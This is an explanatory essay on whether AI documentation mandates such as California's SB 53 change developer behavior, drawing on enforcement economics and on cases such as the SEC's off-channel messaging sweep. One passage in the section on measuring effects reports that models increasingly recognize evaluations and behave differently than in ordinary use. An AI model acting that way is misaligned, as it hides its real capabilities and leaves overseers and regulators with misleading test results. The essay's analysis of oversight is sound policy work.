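# Do documentation mandates for AI developers change behavior or just create paperwork?

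## What is a documentation mandate, and what counts as a change in behavior?

A documentation mandate is a legal duty to create, keep, file or publish records of what an organization does. Governments have long imposed such duties in many fields. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stockbrokers, adopted its rules on brokers' records in 1940, according to the SEC's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025). English hospitals report patient injuries to a national database, and police forces keep counts of crimes.

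More recently, legislators have turned to companies that build AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the EU's AI Act, a South Korean framework law and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) among the early laws with transparency requirements for AI. SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which the law defines as companies that train models above a set computing threshold. It is narrower than its 2024 predecessor, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Analysts at the California Assembly described SB 53 as a light-touch approach that relies on transparency to make developers safe and accountable. The open question, in the words of Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), is whether disclosure-centered regulation "adequately addresses catastrophic risk from frontier AI".

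Suppose that before releasing a new model, a company must write down the result of one test of whether the model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The company might test more carefully because a named employee now has to sign the result. It might delay the release for a month while engineers fix the problems it found in testing. Or it might run the same test it had already planned, on the same day, and add a report.

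AI companies already write two documents that are relevant to a case like this. A safety framework sets out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Much of a typical framework consists of if-then commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices build such a weapon, the company will add security measures and limits on use. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a particular model, giving its test results, limits and safeguards.

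### Four duties

*Definitions*, the glossary of the Paperwork Reduction Act in the U.S. Code, groups duties to maintain, retain, disclose and report on records under the single term "recordkeeping." This makes it easier to add up the burden of federal paperwork, but separating the four duties helps when asking how each affects a company.

A duty to *create* a record affects work as it happens. An employee who must record a test result, for example, has to get one first. Brokers must create records of their financial condition and operations and keep them up to date, and SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write a safety framework.

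A duty to *retain* a record has no immediate effect, but it lets someone examine the record later. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, a broker must keep copies of its business communications for at least three years. US regulators have fined financial firms billions of dollars over off-channel communications, which are business messages on personal phones or apps that the firm does not archive. SB 53's retention duty is much narrower, because the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers only what a developer redacts from its published documents, which it must keep in unredacted form for five years. In the weapon-test example, the duty would not cover most of the raw logs behind the published summary.

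A duty to *file* requires a developer to send its records to a reader with legal power. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. How much this achieves depends on whether the agency can use the summaries. The U.S. Code uses the term "practical utility" for an agency's ability to process information in a timely and useful fashion. If nobody at the agency has the time or training to read a summary, filing it has about the same effect as keeping it in the company's own records.

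A duty to *publish* makes the information available to everyone else, including rivals, journalists, investors and outside researchers. It also changes how people write, because the company knows who will be reading. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a model, and a system card that contains the right information meets that requirement.

### Rules about records and rules about conduct

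A conduct rule governs an activity, and a records rule governs what people write down about it. In finance, for example, brokers must hold enough capital to meet their obligations, and they must also preserve the calculations showing how much they hold. A broker that runs short of capital violates the conduct rule even if its worksheets are in perfect order, and a solvent broker that throws its worksheets away violates the records rule.

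SB 53 also contains both kinds of rule. The duty to publish a summary of risk assessments at release is a records rule. The duty to comply with one's own safety framework is a conduct rule, but the developer writes its content. If a company's framework promises a biological weapons test before every release and the company skips the test, it has broken a conduct rule. A company that promised a weaker test is held only to that test. The line between records and conduct is therefore less clear for AI developers than for brokers, and how much the conduct rule requires depends largely on how specific the framework is.

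Under strict liability, someone is liable for a failure no matter how much care they took to prevent it. The communications paragraph of the brokers' rule comes close to this in its wording, since it requires firms to preserve the messages and has no exception for firms that tried hard to do so. SB 53, by contrast, exempts a false statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

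The audit rate is the probability that a regulator examines a given firm's records in a given period. If an agency examines one firm in five each year, the annual audit rate is 20%. Direct monitoring means observing the activity itself, through on-site inspectors, the regulator's own tests or live access to data. *Regulatory Monitors*, a legal study of nineteen large US federal regulators, traces how these agencies gained the power to collect documents remotely and to enter private premises without suspicion of wrongdoing. Most large regulators therefore combine records review with direct monitoring, and a records rule on its own is fairly unusual.

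### The five-step ladder

An argument about whether a mandate "works" tends to go in circles because people mean different things by the word. The effect can travel a short way or a long way:

1. The document exists.
2. The document is accurate.
3. People organize their work differently because of it.
4. They make different decisions.
5. Less harm follows.

A mandate changes behavior, in any sense that would justify a law, when it changes how people organize their work or what they decide. Whether the required documents exist and are accurate tells us only about the documents. Harm comes last because it is the reason the other outcomes matter.

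A change counts only if the company made it because of the mandate. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators acknowledge that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. A framework on a company's website in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the law changed anything, even at the bottom of the ladder. Measuring the law's effect requires comparing what the company did with what it would have done without the law, and nobody can observe the latter.

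In the earlier weapon test example, suppose the company's framework commits it to extra safeguards if the model answers more than 60% of a set of expert questions correctly. Before the mandate, two employees ran the test in launch week. After the mandate, they still run it in launch week, the model scores 52%, and one of them spends an afternoon writing up the result. The report is accurate, but nothing else about the company has changed. A regulator who checks only for a truthful report would record full compliance.

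Scholars of regulation call this symbolic compliance, meaning that an organization adopts the documents and offices a rule requires but leaves the decisions they should govern unchanged. It is hard to spot partly because nobody in the story has lied or cut corners.

Now suppose the company moves the test a month earlier because the report needs a signature and the person signing wants time to ask questions. This changes how people work, but it still may not affect the decision if executives have already announced the launch date and nobody is willing to move it. Suppose instead that the score comes in at 58%, the signatory is uneasy about the margin, and the company spends three weeks building a better filter that it would otherwise have skipped. The mandate has now changed a decision. Whether it has reduced harm depends on things outside the company. The filter may be easy to get around,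 a would-be attacker may find the same help in a rival's model, or there may have been no attacker.

A record can also describe a test accurately and still be wrong about the model. Bengio and colleagues note that models have become more likely to recognize when they are being evaluated and to behave differently than in ordinary use. They also warn that finding no risk does not show that the risk is low, since testers with limited access or resources often miss flaws. A system card could accurately report the 52% even if the model would do far better outside the test.

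The steps on the ladder don't always happen in order. An executive might drop a risky release to avoid having to describe it in public, so the decision changes but no document is written. Behavior can also change for the worse, if staff stop running tests whose results they would rather not write down. Still, most mandates start at the bottom rung. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, the closing chapter of a study of dangerous industries such as offshore drilling and pipelines, describes rules that require safety plans and programs as "means-based", meaning that they require actions that should improve safety but don't require firms to reach any particular level of it.

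### Why harm is the hardest step to measure

Frontier AI laws deliberately target rare harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. TRB's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* says that a safety rule is inherently difficult to assess when its main purpose is to prevent failures that would rarely happen anyway.

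A simple calculation shows how hard it is to tell from an absence of disasters whether a mandate works. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a disaster is 2% a year without a mandate and 1% with one that works. The probability of ten years without a disaster is then 0.98^10, or about 82%, if the mandate did nothing, and 0.99^10, or about 90%, if it worked. Someone who initially thought the mandate had a 50% chance of working should therefore raise that estimate to only about 53% after a decade without a disaster. On this evidence alone, it would take almost three centuries to raise the odds to 20 to 1. The calculation also assumes that the underlying risk stays constant, which is plainly untrue for AI.

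One way around this is to compare firms that document well with firms that do not, using a more common harm. But these firms differ before anyone writes anything down. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001*, a study of a voluntary standard for managing workplace safety, matched workplaces that adopted certified safety-management systems with 12,297 that did not. At three-year follow-up, the adopters' rate of severe accidents was 15% lower, but it had already been 14% lower two years before certification. Either safer workplaces were the ones that signed up, or the adopters had already improved by then. The study detected no added benefit from certification itself.

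Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined data on certification to the same standard with injury records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They too found that certified workplaces were safer to begin with, but they also found that injuries fell further after certification. So a rule about procedures can reduce harm, though in both studies a simple comparison of adopters with everyone else would overstate the effect.

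A compulsory rule removes companies' choice about whether to comply, but it also removes the comparison group researchers need. SB 53's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and companies below that line are different enough to make a poor comparison. An essay in The Regulatory Review ranks randomized experiments as the best way to evaluate regulations, followed by statistical studies that isolate the rule's effect and then matched case studies. Because there are perhaps only a handful of frontier AI companies, researchers will probably have to rely on case studies for some time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to assess in detail how the new requirements would affect practices or outcomes.

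Regulators in other dangerous industries try to get more data by counting near misses, the small failures that come before a large one, because these are much more common than disasters. The National Academies committee recommends this as a partial substitute for counting disasters. But someone has to notice and report near misses, so a mandate that improves reporting will raise the count.

Crime figures for England and Wales show how far this can mislead. Between 2015 and 2019 the number of crimes that police recorded rose, while a large household survey that asks people whether they have been victims generally continued to show a fall. ONS, the national statistics office, attributes the gap mainly to better recording. Inspectors estimated that police properly recorded 67% of the violent crimes brought to their attention in 2014, and 90% by 2021. That improvement would raise the count by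 about a third even if the amount of violence stayed the same. The survey also undercounts some crimes. In one year, its face-to-face questions found 72,000 victims of domestic violence, while a confidential questionnaire put the number at about 491,000.

Hospitals are closer to the AI case because they report on themselves. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, studied England's national database of patient safety incidents. Acute hospitals filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, and over a million in 2013 alone. Hospitals are unlikely to have become that much more dangerous. The researchers found no significant link across hospitals between the number of incidents reported and the death rate. Staff reported somewhat more where they felt management encouraged it and somewhat less where management punished people,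 though the correlations were weak. The researchers advised against using reporting rates to measure hospital safety.

California will soon produce numbers of this kind. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and from January 1, 2027 the office must compile a yearly summary. If the total rises, models may have become more dangerous, or developers may have become better at noticing incidents. The office will pool and anonymize the reports, so outsiders will not be able to check whether the increase came from the most careless developer or the most watchful one. Telling these explanations apart would require a second count that does not depend on developers' reports, just as the crime survey does not depend on the police.

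## Why would a regulator require records instead of watching directly?

US law requires the Department of Agriculture to keep inspectors in meat plants continuously. For decades they examined carcasses by sight and smell, a method called "poke and sniff". This is about as close as a regulator can get to watching an industry directly, but inspectors rarely find bacteria this way. In 1996 the department therefore began requiring each plant to analyze its own hazards, set limits at the critical points in its process, and keep extensive records of whether it stayed within them. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) uses this change as one of its main examples of a government asking firms to manage a risk that the government cannot easily see.

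Requiring records makes the regulator depend on what firms write about themselves, and incident counts have the same weakness. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when this dependence is worth accepting.

### When breaking a rule pays

The modern analysis begins with the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to be better off than if they spent the same time and resources on something else. Suppose an offense brings a gain Y, the authorities catch the offender with probability p, and the punishment costs the offender f. The expected utility of the offense is then

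p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U converts money into satisfaction. For someone who is indifferent to risk, this simplifies to Y − pf. A penalty therefore deters a violation when the gain is smaller than the probability of detection times the sanction.

A hypothetical company would save $10 million by releasing a product without a required safety test. The regulator audits 5% of companies each year, an audit always uncovers a skipped test, and the sanction is $300 million. The expected sanction is 5% of $300 million, or $15 million, so a company that cares only about money will run the test. If the sanction were $150 million, the expected sanction would be $7.5 million, and the company would skip the test.

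The same expected penalty of $15 million could come from a 10% audit rate and a $150 million sanction, or from a 1% rate and a $1.5 billion sanction. Since inspectors cost money and fines mostly transfer it, a government can save by auditing less and fining more. In their survey *Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) give the example of a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection, which deters a risk-neutral offender as well as a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance.

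Taken to its limit, the argument implies that regulators should set enormous fines and hire almost no inspectors. Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons not to go nearly that far. A firm cannot pay more than it owns. Many people dislike risk, so even a small chance of ruin makes them worse off. One audit usually covers many rules, so audits must be frequent enough to deter the worst violations, for which the fine is already at its maximum.

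Regulators also make mistakes, and these weaken deterrence. Clearing a guilty firm lowers the expected penalty for violating, and punishing an innocent one lowers the benefit of complying. Suppose audits clear 25% of violators and wrongly condemn 10% of compliant firms. Violating then raises the company's expected sanction in the example by only 65% of $15 million, or $9.75 million. That is less than the $10 million it gains by skipping the test, so it skips the test.

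A regulator can instead raise the probability of detection. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly think certainty of punishment deters more than severity, although in his model this holds only if offenders like taking risks. Detection is expensive because it takes people. Wages and salaries made up 85–90% of American police costs in the 1960s. Technologies such as fingerprinting and wiretapping make detection cheaper, and compulsory records can too.

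### What a record adds to an inspection

Suppose a plant breaks a safety rule on one of its 250 working days each year. An inspector who visits on a random day has a 0.4% chance of seeing it. An inspector who comes at the end of the year and reads the logs for 25 randomly chosen days has a 10% chance of finding it, if the plant kept the logs honestly. To have the same chance of seeing it in person, an inspector would need to visit on 25 different days.

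Records also let the regulator choose when to look. It can wait for a complaint, an accident or a suspicious pattern at another firm, and then review events that no inspector saw. A plant that doesn't know which days an auditor will pick has to act as though any day could be checked.

Some of what the regulator saves by requiring records is a cost shifted to the firm, which now pays someone to write the logs. Society gains only where the firm can record an event more cheaply than the government can observe it. That is often true, since the firm's employees are already present. But the firm's cost isn't in the regulator's budget, so the regulator has little reason to notice when it asks for too much.

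Records also help a government punish dangerous conduct before anyone is hurt. Polinsky and Shavell describe a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. The government could hold the firm liable for $10 million if the tank ruptures, or it could charge $1 million for using such a tank at all. Both give a risk-neutral firm the right incentive, but a firm with only $2 million in assets can't pay for the full harm, so the threat of liability deters it too little. For harms that could exceed a company's entire value, a penalty for the dangerous act may be the only one that deters much. An inspector can see that a tank is substandard, but a regulator may never learn that a company skipped a safety test unless the company had to record its tests.

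### The company's four choices

All of this assumes that the record is honest, but the company knows it is writing the evidence that the regulator would use against it. In the example, the company can run the test, skip it and record that honestly, skip it and keep no record, or skip it and write a false record.

Suppose a company faces a $1 million sanction under the law for a missing record, and that without a record the regulator cannot prove the company skipped the test. Suppose also that an audit exposes a false record one time in four, and that the company then faces the full $300 million sanction.

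| Choice | Expected sanction | Net result for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Run the test | $0 | $0 |
| Skip it and record that honestly | $15 million | −$5 million |
| Skip it and keep no record | $50,000 | +$9.95 million |
| Skip it and falsify the record | $3.75 million | +$6.25 million |

The $300 million conduct sanction deters only a company that would be honest about breaking the rule. Any other company skips the test and the paperwork and accepts a 5% chance of a $1 million sanction for the missing record. At that audit rate, the sanction for a missing record has to exceed $200 million to make skipping it unprofitable, because 5% of $200 million is the $10 million the company gains.

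An auditor who finds a gap in the records will probably ask questions. If this lets the auditor prove half the time that the developer skipped the test, the expected sanction rises to about $7.5 million, which is still too low to deter skipping it.

If the legislature raises the sanction for a missing record to $250 million, keeping no record becomes a losing choice, with an expected sanction of $12.5 million. Falsifying still leaves the company $6.25 million ahead, so the company switches from keeping no records to keeping false ones. Because the regulator has only a 1.25% chance of both auditing the company and catching the lie, deterring falsification through the sanction alone would take more than $800 million.

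The regulator could instead audit more often or get better at spotting lies. With the sanction at $300 million, it would be enough to raise the audit rate above about 13%, or to keep it at 5% and catch more than two-thirds of the false records it audits.

Real companies are less calculating than this one, and Becker gives a reason to expect some of them to leave a trail. He observed that cash has an advantage over checks in illegal deals because it leaves no record, but a business that kept nothing in writing would struggle to operate. Falsifying records also requires willing employees. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a firm can threaten its staff only with lost pay or dismissal, so the prospect of prison may deter employees when a fine on the firm would not.

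### Evidence that is expensive to fake

Legislators can deal with missing records fairly simply by presuming that a company with no test record skipped the test. A missing record then carries the full $300 million sanction, and the expected cost returns to $15 million. Economists have argued more generally that a fact finder who assumes the worst about anything left out can learn everything from someone who withholds information but never lies.

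Sanchirico (2001), in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, shows how much depends on assuming that an agent never lies. In one illustration, an agent knows that a number from one to ten is three, but wants others to think it is higher. If the agent can't lie, it may report any range that includes the true number. When the listener always assumes the lowest number in the range, the agent's best report is a range that starts at three, which reveals the truth. If the agent can lie, it reports ten. Making lying a crime doesn't solve the problem by itself, because somebody still has to prove the lie.

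Sanchirico proposes asking for evidence that costs more to produce if the firm has broken the rule. In his main example, complying with a regulation costs a firm $100,000. The regulator demands a presentation that costs a compliant firm $20,000 to prepare and a noncompliant firm $140,000. Any firm that does not make the presentation pays a $130,000 fine.

A firm that complied will spend the $20,000 to avoid the $130,000 fine. A firm that did not comply would have to spend $140,000 to avoid it, so it pays the fine. Compliance therefore saves the firm $110,000 at the hearing. Since complying costs $100,000, the firm complies, and the review board never has to work out what happened inside it.

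The requirement works only because the presentation costs less for a firm that has complied. If it cost $20,000 whether or not the firm had complied, every firm would make it and none would have a reason to spend the $100,000. A signed statement that "we tested the product thoroughly" has this problem because it takes the same few minutes to write either way.

In the four-choice example, suppose a convincing false record costs $4 million more to produce than an honest one. The gain from falsifying falls from $10 million to $6 million, and the sanction needed to deter it falls from $800 million to $480 million. If the forgery costs more than $10 million extra, no sanction for falsification is necessary. So a regulator can get some of the effect of a bigger fine by demanding records that are expensive to forge. A summary is much easier to invent than thousands of time-stamped machine readings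 that must match other departments' purchasing, staffing and computing records.

Sanchirico's model considers only evidence from the regulated party, though he notes that actual enforcement nearly always combines it with information from other sources. His analysis explains why such evidence can work at all but gives little reason to rely on it alone.

### The price of a confession

Some documentation mandates ask firms to report their own violations or accidents. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, asked what a government gains from self-reporting and how much it should fine those who come forward. In their model, a violator reports if the fine for reporting is no more than the audit probability times the sanction for staying silent. With a 5% audit rate and a $300 million sanction, a company would report if the fine were $15 million or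 less.

Such a fine barely changes deterrence, despite the 95% discount. The violator used to face an uncertain sanction worth $15 million on average and now pays almost the same amount for certain. A company that stands to gain $10 million from skipping the test still runs it. Reporting matters more for violations that nobody planned. If managers discover in June that a contractor never ran a test in March, the low fine gives them a reason to report it.

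The government benefits because it no longer has to investigate companies that have already confessed. Companies that dislike risk benefit too, because a known cost replaces a small chance of a very large one. Kaplow and Shavell add that an early report of something like a toxic spill may help limit the damage. However, processing reports costs money. In the simple version of their model, with a 5% audit rate, the government saves money only if handling a report and collecting the payment costs less than about one-nineteenth as much as an audit.

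Their model can also help a regulator choose which companies to audit. When violations differ in severity, the ideal scheme gives the most frequent audits to companies that report no violation, and none to those that confess to the worst violations and pay the highest fine. On this analysis, a regulator should spend more of its auditing time on companies that reported no incidents than on those that sent in alarming reports.

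Still, the fine for reporting can't exceed what the company expects to pay if it hides the violation. In the four-choice example, a company that hides a violation by keeping no record expects to pay only $50,000, so it won't report if the fine for reporting is $15 million. If the company would falsify the record instead, the limit is $3.75 million. Kaplow and Shavell's formula gives the same figure when it allows for audits that wrongly clear violators, because it then multiplies the $15 million by the one-in-four chance that the audit is correct. Self-reporting makes an existing detection system cheaper to run, but it can't make up for weak detection.

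Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why violators in practice often stay silent. Some underestimate the chance or size of the penalty, some know they are especially unlikely to be caught, and some don't realize they have broken a rule, such as a firm unaware that a chemical it uses is regulated. Governments also often offer discounts that are too small. In the example, a government that halved the $300 million sanction for companies that confess might think itself generous, but a company that confessed would pay $150 million to avoid an expected cost of $15 million.

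### Requiring a plan

Test results and incident reports record what happened, but many documentation mandates require a plan. Coglianese and Lazer explain why a regulator might want one. They divide what a firm does into planning, acting and producing results. A technology rule specifies how the firm must act, for example by requiring a particular filter. A performance rule sets a result, such as a maximum level of pollution. What they call management-based regulation covers planning by requiring the firm to analyze its own risks and write procedures for controlling them.

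Rules that require a particular technology work well when firms are similar and their methods are stable, because one good design suits nearly all of them, while rules that set performance standards work well when the government can measure results cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the case for management-based rules is strongest when neither condition holds. Firms then know far more than the government about their own operations, and a duty to plan is meant to make them use that knowledge for the public's benefit. They treat disclosure requirements as an elementary form of the same approach when the purpose is to make managers pay attention to something they would otherwise ignore.

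Whether the firm then acts depends on its incentives at two points. Before planning, it weighs the cost of planning against the benefit it expects. After planning, it weighs the cost of carrying out the plan against the benefit. If both comparisons favor action, the government needs no mandate. If only the second does, requiring the firm to plan is enough, because it will then choose to act on what it finds. Massachusetts applied this reasoning in a law that requires firms using large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out the plan. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. The figure is self-reported and doesn't show how many of the projects they would have done anyway.

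Coglianese and Lazer think the most common situation is also the hardest, because the firm would neither plan nor follow through by choice. The government then has to enforce both, and enforcing follow-through can undermine planning. In one of their examples, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. Planning is then worth $100,000 to the firm, so it will plan if the work costs less than that. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The expected value of planning falls to minus $100,000, so the firm would rather not plan.

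A firm that is required to plan can still look less hard for problems, or hide what it finds. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that the regulator needs to see the data behind the plan, have the expertise to judge whether the plan fits the data, and be able to check whether the firm carries it out. If the regulator can't judge the planning, they expect firms to write plans that minimize their costs. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers both to write a safety framework and to follow it, so its regulator has this harder job.

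A regulator can specify what a plan must contain. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rules on chemical accidents list the situations that operating procedures must cover, from initial startup to emergency shutdown, and require refresher training at least every three years. Massachusetts requires only a good-faith and reasonable effort to identify options. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, but each added requirement replaces the firm's judgment with the regulator's, even though the reason for using this kind of rule was that the firm knows more.

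### Effort moves to what the regulator measures

Even an honest firm with a sound plan has limited hours to spend on safety. Economists call the resulting difficulty the multitask problem. In its best-known treatment, *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out to explain, among other things, why employers pay fixed salaries even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to bonuses. Most jobs combine tasks that are easy to measure with tasks that are not. When a bonus rewards only the measurable task, workers lose potential pay by spending time on the others, so they put less effort into them. The standard example is a teacher who spends less time on creativity because her pay depends on exam scores.

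Suppose a safety team has 200 hours before a product release. Without outside pressure, it would spend 160 hours looking for dangerous flaws and 40 writing up the results. An auditor can see whether the write-up is complete, but not whether the team looked in the right places. If the company fears a penalty for gaps in the record, the team might move 60 hours from testing to writing. The record would improve, but the team would test the product less without breaking any rule.

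Heavy penalties for missing records make this worse, because honest firms lose documents too. Suppose a compliant company thinks an audit would have a 10% chance of finding an accidental gap. With a 5% audit rate and a $200 million sanction, its expected cost is $1 million a year, and it would willingly spend nearly that much on checking files. Polinsky and Shavell describe the general pattern, in which the risk of a mistaken penalty leads people to take excessive precautions.

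The four-choice example supports a records sanction of $200 million or more, but the multitask problem is a reason for a weak one, just as it is a reason for fixed salaries. The better choice depends largely on whether producing the record takes effort away from the safety work or requires doing it. A team can only submit the raw output of a test by running the test, so more pressure for that record means more testing, whereas a team that has to submit a 60-page narrative can add pages without testing anything. A heavy sanction therefore makes most sense for the few records that a firm can hardly produce without doing the work, and a light one for the rest. A company can also reduce the multitask problem by having different people do the paperwork and run the tests, though the paperwork will still take some of the testers' time.

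### When records can replace inspectors

Records can substitute for direct monitoring when someone outside the firm holds a matching copy. If a broker invents a trade, the supposed buyer has no record of it, and if a firm overstates its cash, the bank's statement shows the lower balance. An auditor can check thousands of such entries from an office and will catch most lies. That is why a $300 million sanction is sufficient in the four-choice example.

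It also helps if the regulator knows which records ought to exist. A plant that operates every day should have a log for every day, so a missing one stands out. A company that tests only when its engineers think of something to test can lose an unwelcome result without leaving a visible gap. The regulator must also be able to wait, because reading logs in December can't prevent a fire in March. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded and sank in 2010, the US Department of the Interior doubled its number of offshore energy inspectors, according to *Regulatory Monitors*.

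Watching is sometimes cheaper than requiring records. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of police at the roadside, where one officer can easily spot any violation within sight. Even if some drivers reported their own speeding in advance, the police would need almost as many officers to deter everyone else, so the reports would save very little.

Where these conditions fail, records are still useful, but only alongside some direct monitoring. The inspector's job then changes from catching violations to checking whether the records are true. For example, the US Department of Agriculture kept its inspectors in meat plants after 1996 and added its own sampling for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, which gave it a measure of contamination that did not depend on the plants' records. But the inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plants' plans, according to a 2002 government report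 cited by Coglianese and Lazer.

Direct monitoring can also work poorly. *Enforcing Government Policy* (Cohen and Rubin, 1985) cites a congressional study of hazardous waste sites, which found that a quarter had inadequate wells three and a half years after the deadline and that the Environmental Protection Agency had given informal warnings or done nothing. Inspectors who find violations but impose no sanction deter no better than auditors who find nothing, because the expected sanction in Becker's condition is zero in both cases.

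Usually, no one outside the company has a separate record of an AI model's safety test result. A regulator could create one by rerunning the test, as long as the developer had kept that version of the model and the test materials. It would not need to do this for every release. In the four-choice example, rerunning tests during the existing 5% of audits would deter falsification if the reruns exposed more than two-thirds of the false results.

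## What were the off-channel messaging cases?

In the off-channel messaging cases, American regulators penalized financial firms for failing to keep records of employees' business messages. While investigating some of JPMorgan's trading, regulators obtained messages from a third party and saw that the bank's traders had been discussing business by text and WhatsApp. The bank had not kept copies. Its settlement in December 2021 began a campaign in which financial firms paid billions of dollars. Regulators did not have to show that anyone had used the missing messages to cheat a client.

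### What financial firms must keep

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC decide which records brokers must make, keep and hand over, and the SEC used that power to write Rule 17a-4. Paragraph (b)(4) requires a broker to keep, for three years, the originals of all communications it receives and copies of all those it sends that relate to its "business as such". For the first two years, these must be easily accessible. When SEC staff ask for records, the broker must produce them promptly.

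The SEC applies this rule based on what a message is about, regardless of who owns the phone. A banker's text to a client about a share sale counts even if the banker sent it from home on a private phone. But the rule does not define "business as such". A message reading "sell 5,000 at the open" clearly concerns a broker's business and one about a colleague's birthday clearly does not, but it is unclear whether the rule covers a text telling a client "running ten minutes late". Two SEC commissioners complained of a "lack of clarity" about which communications the rules cover, according to Morgan Lewis' *The SEC’s Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty* (2024).

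Investment advisers, who manage other people's money or sell advice about securities, answer to a different statute and a more specific rule. Rule 204-2(a)(7) under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 lists the subjects that matter:

- recommendations and advice, whether given or only proposed
- the receipt or delivery of money or securities
- the placing or execution of orders to buy or sell
- the past performance of portfolios or recommendations

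An adviser must keep written messages on these subjects for at least five years. The list doesn't cover a text about the office rent, but a broker would have to decide whether the rent was part of its "business as such".

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and swaps, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as oil or an interest rate. It has its own recordkeeping rules and expects firms to hand over records promptly. A large bank usually trades both securities and these contracts, so its staff's text messages can break both agencies' rules.

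In 2001 the SEC called preserved records "the primary means of monitoring compliance with applicable securities laws", and it repeated the phrase in a 2024 order settling one of the messaging cases, *In the Matter of Qatalyst Partners LP*.

### JPMorgan

The case began during a CFTC investigation into JPMorgan's trading. The agency's staff had subpoenaed the bank for certain communications, and a third party gave them messages, some of which JPMorgan should have produced under the subpoenas. When the staff raised this, JPMorgan told them it already knew that its employees' use of unapproved channels was widespread and longstanding. The CFTC (2021) traced the practice back to at least July 2015 and found that the bank had failed to keep thousands of business messages.

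According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), the bank's brokerage arm admitted that from January 2018 to November 2020, employees across the firm often discussed securities business by text, WhatsApp and personal email. It also admitted that it had preserved none of these messages. The bank's policies prohibited using these channels for business, but managing directors and other senior supervisors responsible for enforcing those policies also texted about business, and employees did not hide the practice within the firm.

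The missing messages also affected other SEC investigations. During those years the SEC sent JPMorgan subpoenas and voluntary document requests in many investigations. The bank frequently answered without searching its employees' personal devices, so investigators could receive what looked like a full reply and have no reason to ask for more. JPMorgan acknowledged that the SEC's staff had lost access to evidence for long periods, and in some instances permanently. The announcement did not name the investigations or explain how any of them might have ended differently, so outsiders can't judge how much the missing messages mattered.

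JPMorgan paid $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the CFTC to settle charges that it broke their recordkeeping rules and failed to supervise its staff. Neither settlement included a fraud charge.

### The sweep

In September 2021, three months before the JPMorgan settlement, the SEC had started a sweep (an investigation of many firms for the same violation) to find out whether brokers were preserving business messages from personal devices. It announced most of the results in batches.

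| Date | Firms charged | SEC penalties |
|---|---|---|
| December 17, 2021 | 1 (JPMorgan) | $125 million |
| September 27, 2022 | 16 | $1.11 billion |
| August 8, 2023 | 11 | $289 million |
| September 29, 2023 | 10 | $79 million |
| February 9, 2024 | 16 | over $81 million |
| August 14, 2024 | 26 | $392.75 million |
| September 24, 2024 | 12 | $88.2 million |
| January 13, 2025 | 12 | $63.1 million |

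The largest batch of cases covered most of Wall Street. Barclays, Bank of America, Citigroup, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and UBS each paid the SEC $125 million, the same as JPMorgan. Jefferies and Nomura paid $50 million each, and Cantor Fitzgerald paid $10 million. According to the SEC (2022), the firms gathered messages from the personal devices of a sample of staff, including junior and senior investment bankers and traders in shares and bonds. Staff at all 16 firms, including supervisors and senior executives, had used off-channel messaging.

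In August 2023 Wells Fargo became the tenth bank to pay the SEC exactly $125 million. BNP Paribas and the American brokerage arm of Société Générale paid $35 million each, BMO and Mizuho paid $25 million each, and four smaller firms paid between $9 million and $15 million. By then, the SEC had brought 30 actions and ordered more than $1.5 billion in penalties (SEC, 2023). It announced a smaller batch that September (SEC, 2023), and BCLP's *SEC Enforcement Sweep Regarding Off-Channel Communications Net 26 More Settlements* lists another from February 2024.

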